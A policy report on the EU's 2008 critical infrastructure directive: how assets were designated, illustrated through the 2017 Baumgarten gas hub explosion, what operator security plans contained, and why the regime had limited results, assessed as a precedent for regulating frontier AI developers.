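# European critical infrastructure designation as a precedent for regulating frontier AI developers

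## The European regime and the proposal to copy it for AI

Critical infrastructure means the assets and systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, ports and gas pipelines. From 2008 to 2024, under the European Union's Council Directive 2008/114/EC (the ECI Directive), national governments designated energy and transport assets whose failure would significantly affect at least two member states, and had to ensure that each operator had a security plan. The directive was the binding core of a wider policy, the European Programme for Critical Infrastructure Protection (EPCIP). It combined government designation with a written risk analysis for each designated asset, and both ideas now come up in debates over how to govern the most capable AI systems.

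### How the programme came about

EPCIP began as counter-terrorism policy. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. That June, the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government, called for an overall strategy to protect critical infrastructure by the end of the year. *Presidency conclusions* (2004), as published by Agence Europe, places the request under the heading of the fight against terrorism. The leaders addressed it to the Council, where national ministers sit, but later EU documents treat it as a request to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its laws.

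The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure Protection in the fight against terrorism* (October 2004) contained the first outline of EPCIP. Much of its reasoning concerned cascading failures, such as an attack on the electricity supply that may also stop sewage plants and waterworks. Europe had too many potentially critical assets to protect them all through common measures, so the Commission wanted to concentrate on those with cross-border effects and leave the rest to the member states. Owners and operators would keep the main responsibility for managing risk. The Commission's list of critical infrastructure was far wider than that of the 2008 directive, and included hospitals, banks, the food supply and, under information technology, software. The Commission also considered its own independent inspections the only efficient way to guarantee that security rules were put into practice,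 but the directive did not give it the power to carry them out.

The London bombings of July 2005 added urgency, and ministers promised to agree a programme by the end of that year. They had settled little by September, when the Council of the European Union's *EU Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2005) set out the open questions for national experts. Governments still had to decide which infrastructure to include and whether a programme prompted by terrorism should also cover other hazards.

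In November the European Commission consulted the public on such questions in its *Green Paper on a European Programme for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2005). It offered three approaches to hazards: treat them all alike, cover them all but put terrorism first, or deal with terrorism alone. It also asked whether an asset should count as European if its loss would affect two member states, or only if it would affect three. A threshold of two would probably produce more designations, while a threshold of three would leave the EU with no role if two neighbours shared an asset and one thought it badly protected but the other refused to act. Twenty-two governments and about 100 private-sector representatives replied. According to the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2006), the governments split evenly both on the threshold and on whether the programme needed legislation.

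In December 2005, justice and home affairs ministers chose a middle course, an all-hazards approach that gave priority to terrorism. Planners would consider natural disasters and technological failures as well as deliberate attacks. The ministers also wanted common objectives and methods where appropriate, but the summary in the European Parliament's *Fight against terrorism* shows that they expected the work to proceed sector by sector because the sectors differed so much.

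The programme followed on 12 December 2006, in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on a European Programme for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2006). Only the part on European critical infrastructure was to be binding. The rest was voluntary and offered expert groups, a network for exchanging good practice and possibly alerts, EU money, and encouragement for governments to run their own programmes. Commission officials had also considered full harmonisation, with identical protection requirements in every country. They set it aside in their impact assessment because it would be expensive for public authorities and would damage trust between companies and government, and they noted that most member states had already ruled it out.

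Even so, the Commission's draft of the binding part went further than the final law. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the Council* (2006), governments would notify the Commission of infrastructure that met common criteria. The Commission would then propose a single European list for adoption through a committee of national representatives, and every operator on the list would have a year to submit a security plan to its national authority. The governments preferred to keep control of the process, and in April 2007 the Council restated that member states were ultimately responsible for arrangements to protect infrastructure within their borders.

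Ministers reached political agreement on the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2008/114/EC* (2008) in June 2008, as the European Parliament's *Identification and designation of European critical infrastructures* notes, and adopted it that December. The directive left designation to the governments concerned and covered only energy and transport. It described itself as a first step and named information and communication technology as the priority for any extension. It remained in force until October 2024, when a broader law on the resilience of critical entities replaced it.

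### Frontier models and the AI Act

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary soon afterwards. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software, interpret an image and carry out a task of many steps, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as processing insurance claims. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train these models on enormous quantities of text and other data, adjusting each model until it predicts the data well. Further training shapes how the model responds to people. The amount of computation used in training is a rough measure of whether a model is at the frontier. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Congress to regulate models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

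Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers guard their weights closely, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The weights of a commercial product may change often. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the pace of incremental updates at close to one a week, and treats this as a reason to regulate firms instead of individual models.

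Most users reach a model through a hosted service and never handle its weights. The developer or a cloud company runs the model in data centres, and users send requests and receive results over the internet. Chatbots work this way, and so do the interfaces through which other businesses build a model into their own products. The host can refuse a request, keep records, change the model overnight or cut off a customer. The hosted service is more like a utility than anything else an AI developer owns or runs, because a bank or hospital that relies on it is disrupted when it stops.

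The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive sets aims that each state must write into its own law. Much of the Act sorts uses of AI by risk, banning a few and attaching conditions to others, including certain uses in recruitment and in running critical infrastructure. Separate rules for general-purpose models place duties on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The Act classes the most capable models as models with systemic risk, and their providers have further duties, including assessing and reducing those risks. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises them. Europe can therefore already single out powerful models and require risk assessments, so anything borrowed from the older regime has to improve on these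 rules.

### The proposal

In the strongest form of the proposal, a public body acting for several countries would adopt criteria for cross-border significance and apply them to AI developers or their models, whether or not the developers volunteered. Each developer on the resulting list would have to file a risk assessment by a fixed date and in a common format. The assessment would cover the most important parts of the developer's operation, the main threat scenarios, how vulnerable each part is, what damage would follow, and the developer's countermeasures. Officials could then compare the filings, tell developers where their analysis is thin, and look for weaknesses that several companies share.

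The AI proposal resembles the European Commission's 2006 draft more than the 2008 directive. The Commission had wanted common criteria, a centrally drawn-up list, and a requirement that operators submit plans, with national supervisors giving feedback on the quality of the risk analysis. A test of the precedent has to distinguish the draft from the directive, because Europe has experience only of the directive, which is weaker.

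The comparison has no recognised author, though several published ideas come near it. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes a report for the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov ask the US government to declare key AI models, companies and supporting industries critical infrastructure. Their definition of the sector lists model weights separately from the platforms that serve models to users. The report deals mainly with attacks on AI companies and their data centres. Designation in the American system mainly gives companies access to federal threat intelligence, security software and incident response, often free of charge, rather than imposing a compulsory risk assessment in a common form.

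*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) comes closer to the European regime in the documents it would require, but borrows more loosely from infrastructure policy, and also draws on nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. It proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file standardised plans setting out the steps they will take and the resources they will commit if a given scenario occurs. The plans deal with what happens once prevention has failed. The scheme has no counterpart to the European test of cross-border significance.

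Much of the American discussion in the Mercatus Center's *Critical Risks* uses the same vocabulary for a different idea, the use of AI inside existing critical infrastructure. One example is the risk assessments that followed a White House order on AI. In that discussion, the power grid is the critical asset and AI is something its operator might install. The proposal this report examines would instead treat the AI developer or the model as the critical asset.

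Designation appeals partly because the list would be short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States debate. It suggests that a government body could assess so few itself, perhaps faster than a new industry of private assessors could. Anthropic's proposal to Congress is also deliberately narrow. Quartz reported that the rules would apply only to companies that meet the computing threshold and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise favours frontier legislation aimed at large developers, not at models or uses. The European programme was similarly selective from the start, because the Commission had accepted in 2004 that it could not protect everything.

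The reason for acting above the national level is cross-border harm. Commission officials argued in the impact assessment that a country could spend heavily on its side of a shared network and remain exposed through a neighbour that did not. They added that companies working in several countries were paying for duplicate security measures under different national rules. Both points apply fairly well to AI. A hosted model can have customers in every member state, so a failure at one company may reach all of them at once, and developers also face differing laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with international approaches, against the background of a wish to replace the patchwork of state rules with one federal framework. Safety frameworks and risk assessments are among the four measures that recur in them, which suggests that a common form for the filings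 could build on what they already share.

The European regime also leaves the analysis to the organisation that knows the system best. The Commission's Green Paper described the operator security plan as a possible "bottom up approach" that would give private companies more leeway and more responsibility. The case for this is arguably stronger in AI than in energy. Officials can hire engineers who have spent their careers in power stations, but a new model's developer chose its training data, saw its test results first and can observe how customers use it. Detailed rules written by outsiders would tend to be out of date.

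However, Commission officials warned that even a knowledgeable operator might hold back on security for fear of losing ground to competitors that spent less, and they expected voluntary plans to attract only some of the companies that mattered. Mengesha finds the same incentive among AI developers, because the benefits of preparing for failure spread across society while the costs fall on the firm that slows down or pays for spare capacity. This makes the European model attractive, because the company writes the plan but the law requires it to have one.

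## How assets were designated and what operators had to plan

Under the ECI Directive, a government chose assets using the four steps in Annex III, then held talks with the affected countries. Work on the security plan began only after designation. The gas hub at Baumgarten in eastern Austria is a useful example for tracing this process because an explosion there in December 2017 showed which countries depended on it.

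Baumgarten is a pipeline junction near the Slovak border. It receives mainly Russian gas, sends it on to neighbouring countries and handles the equivalent of a tenth of Europe's gas needs, according to DW's *Major Austrian gas pipeline back online* (2017). On the morning of 12 December 2017, an explosion there started a large fire. The operator, Gas Connect Austria, reported that evening that one person had died and 21 were injured (*Baumgarten*, 2017). Within days it had traced the explosion to a loose cap seal on a newly installed filtering unit, but its spokesman could not yet say whether human error or faulty material was the cause (Insurance Journal, 2017).

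ENTSOG, the association of Europe's gas network operators, recorded disrupted flows from Austria to Hungary, Italy, Slovenia and Croatia. Italy, the worst affected, lost all its Russian imports and declared an emergency, and its price for next-day gas rose from 23.7 to a record 80 euros per megawatt-hour, according to the European Commission's *Quarterly Report on European Gas Markets* (2018). Slovenia declared an early warning, the mildest of the three crisis levels in EU gas law. Gas was flowing again before midnight.

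### Sectoral criteria

The procedure began with sectoral criteria, which described the kinds of asset to examine. The consequences of failure were assessed later. Annex I divided energy and transport into subsectors. Energy covered electricity, oil and gas, and gas included production, refining, treatment, storage, pipelines and liquefied natural gas terminals. Nuclear power stations were covered only in part, because the Council of the European Union left their specifically nuclear elements to nuclear law. Governments did not have to designate an asset in every listed sector.

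The exact criteria are secret, and only their general form is public. Bouchon, Di Mauro and colleagues (2008) at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, explained the procedure for national officials in *Non-Binding Guidelines*. They worked from a late draft of the directive, and governments were free to ignore their advice.

Some criteria specified measurable properties, such as a pipeline's diameter, or a minimum capacity combined with a minimum distance from similar facilities. Others covered a whole network, and the government had to identify the elements whose loss would disrupt it most. A criterion could also name a specific asset. Where no criterion existed, a government could still propose an asset because of its particular situation.

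Baumgarten would almost certainly have passed, whether as a high-capacity facility or as a key element of the gas network, although outsiders cannot check this because the figures are secret. It was less clear what Austria should assess, because the directive's phrase "an asset, system or part thereof" could mean the whole site, one of the pipelines leaving it or a single piece of equipment. Bouchon and colleagues advised officials to work at the level where a loss would affect users and an operator could be identified. For Baumgarten, that suggests the site or its transit lines. The security plan would cover the filtering unit later.

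### The definition of critical infrastructure

Next, the government asked whether the asset met the directive's definition of critical infrastructure. It had to be essential to vital functions of society, and its disruption or destruction had to have a significant impact in a member state. Officials could judge significance by their existing national method or scale down the cross-cutting criteria to one country. If the asset provided an essential service, they also had to consider what alternatives people had and how long the disruption and recovery would last.

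Baumgarten is an awkward case because Austria, the host country, barely suffered. Gas Connect Austria said that Austria's supply was never at risk, and according to the European Commission's gas market report, companies drew more gas from storage. The definition refers to an impact in "a Member State", so on its wording Italy's losses could count. Bouchon and colleagues, however, treated the step as the host's judgement under its own criteria. An asset that failed any step dropped out of the procedure, so a government that considered only its own consumers could have ended the process before anyone counted the harm to its neighbours.

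Austria would probably still have kept the hub in the procedure. Storage that covers a day's lost supply may not cover a month's, and few governments would call their main gas junction inessential. The risk was greater for assets that mainly serve other countries, such as a transit pipeline with few customers along its route.

The definition was also narrower than the one considered during the negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of Proceedings* (2007), a record of working-party talks that September, contains a draft with a separate category for hazardous assets, which would have qualified if their destruction did serious direct harm, even if no service stopped. The British government wanted to exclude hazardous sectors from designation, and listed these as nuclear, chemicals and dams. Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had not yet accepted the category either.

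The final directive includes only the part of the definition that concerns failure to maintain vital functions. Bouchon and colleagues therefore based the whole assessment on "loss of service", meaning an unacceptable fall below the level that users expect. They also told governments to disregard misuse and "weaponisation" in energy and transport. At Baumgarten, designation depended on the loss of gas rather than the fire.

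### The two-state test

An asset that was critical in its own country became a candidate for European status only if its loss would significantly affect at least two member states. The host state then had to identify which other countries the loss might harm. It could do this without contacting them, and Bouchon and colleagues thought it more important to establish whether harm could cross the border than to measure it. They asked whether the asset could significantly affect one or more states other than the host, which implies that the host could be one of the two.

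Governments disagreed until late in the negotiations over how many states had to be affected. In September 2007 Denmark, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom wanted a minimum of three, as did the European Parliament. Germany also opposed the directive as a whole and proposed a Council decision under which governments would exchange information and good practice. The final text kept the minimum at two.

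Baumgarten might not have met the test, which required a significant impact on more than one country. According to ENTSOG, four countries lost gas from Austria, but a reduced flow is not necessarily a significant impact. Italy clearly suffered one. Slovenia's early warning is weaker evidence, and Austria managed by using stored gas. If officials had concluded that only Italy would suffer significantly, the hub would have failed on a literal reading. The 2007 draft would have covered it, because it also counted an asset in one country whose loss would significantly affect a single other country. The final directive dropped that clause.

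A longer outage, lasting several weeks in winter, might have affected Hungary, Slovenia and Austria itself, in which case the hub would have qualified even with a minimum of three countries. The disputed threshold mattered more for simpler links, such as a power line or rail tunnel between two countries.

### The cross-cutting criteria

The last step measured how bad the damage would be. An asset had to meet at least one of the directive's three cross-cutting criteria: casualties, economic effects and public effects. Bouchon and colleagues suggested starting with the criterion the asset seemed most likely to meet and testing the others only if it failed that one.

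The states concerned set the precise thresholds case by case, so there was no common European standard. The Commission was to draw up approximate thresholds with the member states, but these were secret and optional. Each year governments told the Commission how many assets in each sector they had discussed thresholds for. Two similar gas hubs in different parts of Europe could therefore face different thresholds without the public or other governments knowing.

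Officials needed a scenario to apply a threshold, and Bouchon and colleagues recommended a "reasonable worst case", meaning the most damaging course of events that was feasible based on existing knowledge. The cause could be an attack, an accident or a natural disaster. Officials were to ignore fences, firewalls, flood barriers and other protection at the site, because good defences did not make an asset less important. They were to include knock-on effects in other sectors only as far as they could reasonably predict them.

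The casualties criterion covered deaths and any injuries that required more than 24 hours in hospital, and an order-of-magnitude estimate was enough. Bouchon and colleagues counted only casualties related to the loss of service, which on a strict reading would exclude people killed or hurt by the Baumgarten explosion itself. Officials would instead have estimated how many people might die or fall seriously ill if homes went unheated, or if a gas shortage led to power cuts at hospitals.

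The guidelines assessed economic effects on the national economy rather than on any one company. Bouchon and colleagues gave the example of a farmer who loses a year's crop. The national loss is negligible if other farmers can make up the shortfall, but if the country has to import the food, the loss equals the value of the imports. They suggested tracing the effects through the economy with input-output analysis, which uses tables of how much each industry buys from every other. For example, a cut in gas supply reduces the output of factories that burn gas, which leaves their customers short.

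The guidelines also excluded the cost of restoring an energy or transport asset. Euronews' *Four employees sentenced over deadly 2017 gas explosion in Austria* (2022) put the material damage from the explosion at about €50 million, but the cost of rebuilding the hub would not have counted. Lost industrial production in Italy and the extra cost of replacement gas would have counted.

Officials assessed public effects by combining the number of people affected with the severity and duration of the effect. They rated physical suffering and the impact on public confidence as low, medium or high. Physical suffering included lack of heating, while panic and stockpiling were signs of lost confidence. Officials considered disruption of daily life only if an asset had not qualified on either of those criteria. Because hardship grows with time, they were to rate conditions as they would be just before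 the service returned.

Baumgarten is a difficult case because the answer depends on how long a disruption would last. Annex III required governments to consider alternatives and recovery time here too. Bouchon and colleagues gave the example of a pipeline that takes three days to repair and is not critical, because its customers hold four days of stored fuel and so never run out.

By that reasoning the outage of 12 December would not have qualified. It lasted less than a day. Italy doubled its withdrawals from storage within an hour and could have sustained that rate for several days, according to the European Commission's gas market report. It also imported more gas by pipeline, chiefly from Switzerland and Algeria, and through a liquefied gas terminal in the Adriatic.

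But the procedure considered what might happen, and a much longer outage was plausible. The Forties pipeline system in the North Sea shut down on 11 December 2017, the day before the explosion, and stayed shut until 30 December. A similar closure at Baumgarten would have outlasted Italy's few days of rapid withdrawals, at a time when import capacity through Switzerland was already reduced. More shipments of liquefied gas would have arrived, but at extra cost. In that scenario, the hub would probably have met the economic criterion and perhaps the public one. Its status would have depended largely on how long officials assumed repairs would take.

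### Talks between governments

An asset that passed all four steps was still only a candidate. Article 4 required the host state to identify the asset to every state that might be significantly affected, explain why it might qualify, and then open talks with those states. In practice the talks had to start earlier, because the host could not fully apply the cross-cutting criteria to another country without that country's help. The asset was designated only if the host and the affected states agreed.

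The directive also made the host's consent a separate requirement for designation. Bouchon and colleagues described this as a right of veto, which applied even to an asset that met every criterion. If Italy had believed Austria was overlooking Baumgarten, it could have asked the Commission for help. The Commission would have had to pass on the request without delay and try to help the two governments agree, but it could not have overruled Austria.

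The host state's veto weakened the case for the two-state threshold. The lower threshold gave the EU a role in disputes between two neighbours, but a host unwilling to act could still block designation. Austria had a reason to block the designation of Baumgarten, because it would have had to check that the operator had a plan, assess threats and report to the Commission, while much of the benefit went to Italy.

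The Commission proposed the consent clause, which required the host country's acceptance, as a concession during the 2007 talks. Germany and the United Kingdom had opposed the central list of European infrastructure in the Commission's draft, while Austria, Finland and Sweden had wanted ministers rather than a committee to adopt it. Governments later removed the list but kept the clause.

The host state told the operator about the designation and classified the information. Only other governments that might be significantly affected were supposed to know which asset it was. The European Commission could join the talks but could not see details that would identify the asset. Each host told the Commission once a year how many assets it had designated in each sector and how many member states depended on each asset. The Commission could therefore report in 2020 that governments had designated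 94 assets, although it had never received their names under the directive.

The information was kept secret because facts about a weak point in a pipeline or port could help someone attack it. Several recent AI laws require developers to publish safety documents despite this concern. Because of the secrecy, the European Commission could suggest an asset to a government and never learn from governments' official reports what had happened to the suggestion. Nobody outside the process can say whether Austria designated Baumgarten. The Commission's 2020 impact assessment for the law that replaced the directive uses the explosion there as an example of cross-border disruption, but that does not show whether Austria had designated it.

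### What the security plan had to contain

Annex II set the minimum content of an operator security plan in less than a page. The operator had to identify its important assets, analyse the risks to them, then select and prioritise countermeasures. The risk analysis had to consider major threat scenarios, each asset's vulnerability and the potential impact.

Countermeasures were either permanent or graduated. The operator was meant to use permanent measures at all times. These included access control, detection equipment, staff training, crisis procedures and secure information systems. It could switch on graduated measures as the threat rose.

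If Austria had designated Baumgarten, the plan might have begun with the filtering units, the control systems and the junctions that feed the main outgoing pipelines. According to Gas Connect Austria, these pipelines run to Italy, Germany and Hungary. The operator would then have considered how each asset could fail. The table below shows one simple method, in which the operator rates vulnerability and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. The scores are invented for illustration.

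| Threat scenario (illustrative) | Asset | Vulnerability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A seal fails on a newly installed unit | Gas filtering | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| An intruder plants a bomb | Junction of the outgoing pipelines | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Malicious software disables the controls | Control systems | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| The nearby river floods the site | Power supply | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The failed seal ranks first in this example because the unit is new and its fittings have had little time in service. After a few months of safe operation, the operator might lower the vulnerability score from 4 to 2, which would cut the total from 16 to 8 and move the scenario to third place. The ranking can therefore become outdated within months. Euronews reported that the real explosion came one day after a new tank was installed, and that prosecutors said the tank had not been fitted correctly. A yearly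 review could easily have missed a danger that lasted for days.

Graduated measures could have dealt with that problem. The operator might have kept non-essential staff away from new equipment during its first week and asked network companies in Italy and Slovenia to have stored gas ready. A permanent measure would have been an independent pressure test of every new seal before gas entered the unit. For the bomb scenario, the permanent measures would be fences and cameras, with extra patrols whenever the security services gave a warning.

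A plan might not have prevented the explosion, since a contractor can fit a part badly even when the plan covers the right scenario. The programme also gave priority to terrorism, so an operator might well have put more effort into preparing for a bomb than for a failed seal. The damage in Italy was limited mostly by stored gas and other import routes, and the operator at Baumgarten controlled neither. The European Commission's 2020 impact assessment found that such plans tended to concentrate on protecting particular assets, and that many had little or nothing on recovery and keeping services going.

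The directive set no scoring method, and its definition of risk analysis did not mention probability. The Commission's 2020 document, by contrast, defines risk as the likelihood of a threat combined with its consequences. An operator could satisfy Annex II by multiplying scores, as in the table, or by writing three pages of prose. The Commission and governments could develop common guidelines for risk analysis, but no government had to use them. An official comparing two plans might therefore have been unable to tell which site was in greater danger.

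### Deadlines, equivalent plans and the liaison officer

A plan had to be in place within a year of designation. The national authority could extend the deadline in exceptional circumstances but had to notify the Commission. The government first had to check whether the operator already had a suitable plan. If it did, and updated the plan regularly, the government had nothing more to do.

Operators could use any equivalent document that covered the points in Annex II, even if it was not called an operator security plan. Complying with sector rules that already required a similar plan under official oversight was also enough. Operators that already had a supervisor kept the same one. Austria, Finland and the Netherlands had pointed to existing sector rules during the 2007 talks, and the Commission proposed the equivalence clause in response.

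This helped the transport sector more than energy. The guidelines' indicative list of equivalent EU measures covers port and ship security, civil aviation and air navigation, but not gas, oil or electricity. A designated port could probably rely on the plan it already had under port security law. The operator at Baumgarten would have needed its own plan, or an equivalent one under Austrian rules.

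Each designated asset also needed a security liaison officer or equivalent. This person was the contact between the operator and the national authority, and the government had to set up a suitable way for the two to exchange information about risks and threats. Slovakia had suggested in 2007 that the officer or a deputy should be available at all hours, but the final text is less specific and sets no deadline for the appointment. Bouchon and colleagues assumed the appointment would come first, since the authority needed someone to talk to about the plan.

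The liaison officer role made graduated measures workable, because without it an operator might not know that the threat had changed. If Austrian intelligence had learned of a planned attack on gas facilities, the liaison officer at Baumgarten would have received the warning and the company could have raised its level of protection.

Within a year of designating an asset, the government itself had to assess the threats to that type of infrastructure, in Baumgarten's case gas. Every two years it sent the Commission a summary of the risks, threats and vulnerabilities it had found in each sector where it had a designated asset. Anything learned at Baumgarten would therefore have reached the Commission only as part of a general account of Austria's energy sector. The Commission and the member states were to use these summaries to decide whether a sector needed further protection at European level.

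### What the directive did not require

The directive made member states legally responsible for ensuring that each designated energy or transport asset had a security plan. They could do so "by any measures deemed appropriate", including legislation, licence conditions or an informal agreement with the operator. Operators did not have to file standardised risk assessments with Brussels. The European Commission's 2020 impact assessment uses shorthand when it states that the directive required operators to maintain a security plan.

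The directive prescribed minimum content for the plan but no format or template. Operators did not have to send a copy to the Commission or any other EU body, and they had to file it with their own government only if national law required it. The Commission's 2006 draft would have required operators to submit their plans, but negotiators removed that duty.

The Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom objected to compulsory plans in 2007, partly because they feared the public could then work out which sites were on the list. The Commission offered a draft that replaced submission of the plans with a government check that they existed. The draft would also have made governments supervise how operators carried out their plans. The final directive required only that a plan be in place and reviewed regularly.

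The directive had no article on penalties, so an operator with a thin or outdated plan faced no sanction under EU law. Whether it faced one under national law depended on the country. The Commission could take a government to court for failing to put the directive into national law, as it can with any directive.

Austrian courts imposed the penalties for the Baumgarten explosion. In 2022 the regional court in Korneuburg convicted four employees of negligence for failing to meet their safety obligations and gave them suspended prison sentences of ten months, Euronews reported. It also fined a subcontractor €125,000 and acquitted eight other defendants. The case was about how people had done their work, and it would have gone ahead in much the same way without the ECI Directive.

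### Spain's operator plans

Spain asked for much more than the directive did, as any government could. It had approved a national protection plan in May 2007 and drawn up a first catalogue of strategic infrastructure, well before ministers in Brussels reached agreement. According to the preamble to Spain's Law 8/2011 (BOE, 2011), the state would catalogue the infrastructure that provided essential services and organise plans to protect it against physical and computer attacks.

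Article 13 of the Spanish law required critical operators, public and private, to draw up an operator security plan, along with specific protection plans as the authorities determined. Ministerio del Interior's *Real Decreto 704/2011* (2011), the regulation that put the law into effect, required the interior ministry's State Secretariat for Security to set the minimum contents of these plans and make them available to operators. The ministry issued the contents in a resolution published in BOE (2015). Spain also provided for a security delegate at each critical site.

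The Spanish duties applied to infrastructure that mattered to Spain, whether or not its failure would harm another country. If Baumgarten had been a Spanish hub, its operator would have had to write a security plan for the whole company and, if the authorities required it, a separate plan for the site. One national office set the contents of both kinds of plan, so an official in Madrid could compare a gas company's plans with a railway's point by point. The directive alone did not make such comparisons possible, and an operator across the border could comply with it using a document that looked entirely different.

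## What the regime achieved and why it was replaced

By December 2020, twelve years after ministers adopted the ECI Directive, governments had designated 94 assets under it. Two-thirds of these were in three countries in Central and Eastern Europe, and 16 of the 27 member states had designated none. The European Commission published the figures in its impact assessment for the law that later replaced the directive.

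Commission officials had studied the regime twice before, in a 2012–2013 review and a formal evaluation in 2019. Governments did not have to send them the names of the assets or the security plans, so both studies relied largely on what national officials and operators were willing to tell them. Their counts are fairly reliable, but their findings on security are mostly opinion.

### How many assets, and where

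For the directive's first review, an outside contractor studied it and interviewed stakeholders between October 2011 and March 2012. The European Commission's *On the Review of the European Programme for Critical Infrastructure Protection (EPCIP)* (2012) lists 14 designated assets as of February 2012, 13 in energy and one in transport. Most governments had implemented the directive through new or amended rules, but Austria, Estonia, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had only changed their procedures. The Commission's *On a new approach to the European Programme for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) puts the total at fewer than 20 and notes that obvious candidates, such as the main energy transmission networks, were missing.

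Most designations came later. The 2019 evaluation put the total at 93, according to *Evaluation of the proposed European Commission directive on critical entities resilience* (Niemi and Sill Torres, 2022). Only ten governments had designated any assets, and 60% of the designated assets were in two countries.

| Date of count | Designated assets | Of which transport | States with at least one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
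| February 2012 | 14 | 1 | not given |
| August 2013 | fewer than 20 | not given | not given |
| 2019 | 93 | 5 | 10 |
| December 2020 | 94 | not given | 11 |

Some of the concentration may reflect geography. The Druzhba pipeline carried Russian oil directly to five member states and branched out across Eastern Europe, so other countries plainly depended on assets there. The gaps elsewhere are harder to explain. Rotterdam is Europe's largest port, and its goods reach more than 150 other terminals by river and rail. Yet in November 2018 the Dutch justice ministry stated that the Netherlands had no designated assets. The statement appears in the ministry's answers to *DG HOME ECI Directive evaluation* (2018), a questionnaire that the consultancy EY sent to national contact points for the 2019 evaluation.

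The same answers suggest why governments designated so little transport infrastructure. The ministry wrote that national and international rules already covered much of the sector, and that the directive added only marginal value in aviation. A government that designated a port with an existing security plan had to hold talks with its neighbours and report to Brussels, and the designation might not produce a new plan.

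### Whether security improved

The 2012 reviewers found no indication that the directive had improved security in energy or transport, according to the European Parliament's summary. They did see evidence that it had helped governments assess whether protection needed improving.

The timing weakens the first finding. Governments had until January 2011 to apply the directive, and operators had a year from designation to put a plan in place. With 14 assets designated by February 2012, the reviewers had little to observe. By 2013 operators had still written very few new plans, and the European Commission reported mixed opinions on whether security had improved.

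The 2019 evaluators had ten years of experience to examine, but part of their evidence was a survey of opinion. EY asked each national contact point whether they thought protection of designated assets had increased in their country since the directive. The Dutch official answered no. The Netherlands had no designated assets and had been protecting its own critical infrastructure under national rules since before 2008. In ten years, Dutch officials had discussed the cross-cutting criteria with another government once, about transport. The Dutch answer shows that the directive could have little effect on a well-prepared country, but it does not show whether security plans work.

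A better test would have compared how often service failed, and how quickly it returned, at designated sites and similar undesignated ones. The Commission could not have run that comparison without the list of assets. Niemi and Sill Torres report that the 2019 evaluators also criticised the directive for having no monitoring and evaluation framework and no dedicated funding.

The evidence for indirect effects is stronger. Eleven member states introduced laws or other measures to identify critical infrastructure for the first time, and ten began assessing threats to energy and transport. Officials in different countries gained a common vocabulary and could hardly have discussed a shared pipeline without it. The Dutch ministry saw no gain in protection but credited the network of national contact points with improving cooperation with other countries. In 2013 the Commission also noted that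 the existence of a European law had itself encouraged governments to set up national bodies for critical infrastructure.

These changes affected far more infrastructure than the 94 designated assets. The directive probably helped most in countries that had no programme of their own, because it gave officials a reason to start one. A new law on AI developers might not have a similar effect in Europe, which already has the AI Act.

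### Why the results were so limited

The European Commission traced much of the unevenness to vague terms and to the freedom governments had in setting thresholds. A power substation could count as critical in one country while an identical one across the border did not. The evaluators found that security plans also varied, because each government had developed its own idea of what was necessary. On average, three authorities in each country shared responsibility for the regime.

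National traditions widened the differences. Eighteen member states had some form of legislation on critical infrastructure, and the strictest regularly inspected operators' plans and could order operators to spend more on security. Others combined a few duties with voluntary measures, sometimes with no penalty for ignoring the duties. In the most relaxed systems, companies decided whether they were critical. These differences also affected competition, because operators in strict states had to pay for work that rivals in neighbouring states could avoid.

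The directive's legal basis may help explain its loose wording. Ministers adopted it under a treaty article that required unanimity, and a precise threshold or a compulsory template would have given a reluctant minister a reason to veto it.

Another fault was that the usual method of identifying European critical infrastructure could miss some of it. The 2012 reviewers found that almost all governments began with their list of nationally critical infrastructure and removed whatever did not matter abroad. None of the people they interviewed had systematically checked whether assets unimportant at home might be important to another country. Services that belong to no single state, such as European air traffic management, had no obvious place on any national list.

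The directive had another gap because it covered only energy and transport. After a storm in Estonia in October 2019, a power cut affected more than a tenth of the population and disrupted fuel supplies, telecommunications, drinking water and hospitals. A security plan for a power station might address the power cut, but the directive made nobody responsible for planning for the other disruptions, even though energy and transport themselves depend heavily on telecommunications.

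National risk assessments did not fill the gap. Cross-border harm was the reason for the European regime, but most governments had no systematic way of looking for it. A study for the 2020 impact assessment found that only twelve member states used a method designed to identify dependencies between operators in the same country, and five of those recognised that a disruption in one country could cascade into another.

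Operators were not well placed to find these dependencies alone. Commission officials cited a survey of nearly 900 data centre operators and IT practitioners in which about 90% saw no need for a plan to reduce the growing risk of flooding, even though their sites were vulnerable. The case for letting companies write their own risk analysis rests on their knowledge of their own systems, so it is weaker for hazards that originate outside their sites.

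The directive also concentrated on protecting assets rather than keeping services running, which is what matters to the public. For example, Brussels airport stayed closed for about two weeks after the terrorist attack in March 2016, and it handled half its usual number of passengers in the following month. Barriers and guards might reduce the chance of such an attack, but the length of the closure depends on spare capacity, repairs and plans for diverting traffic.

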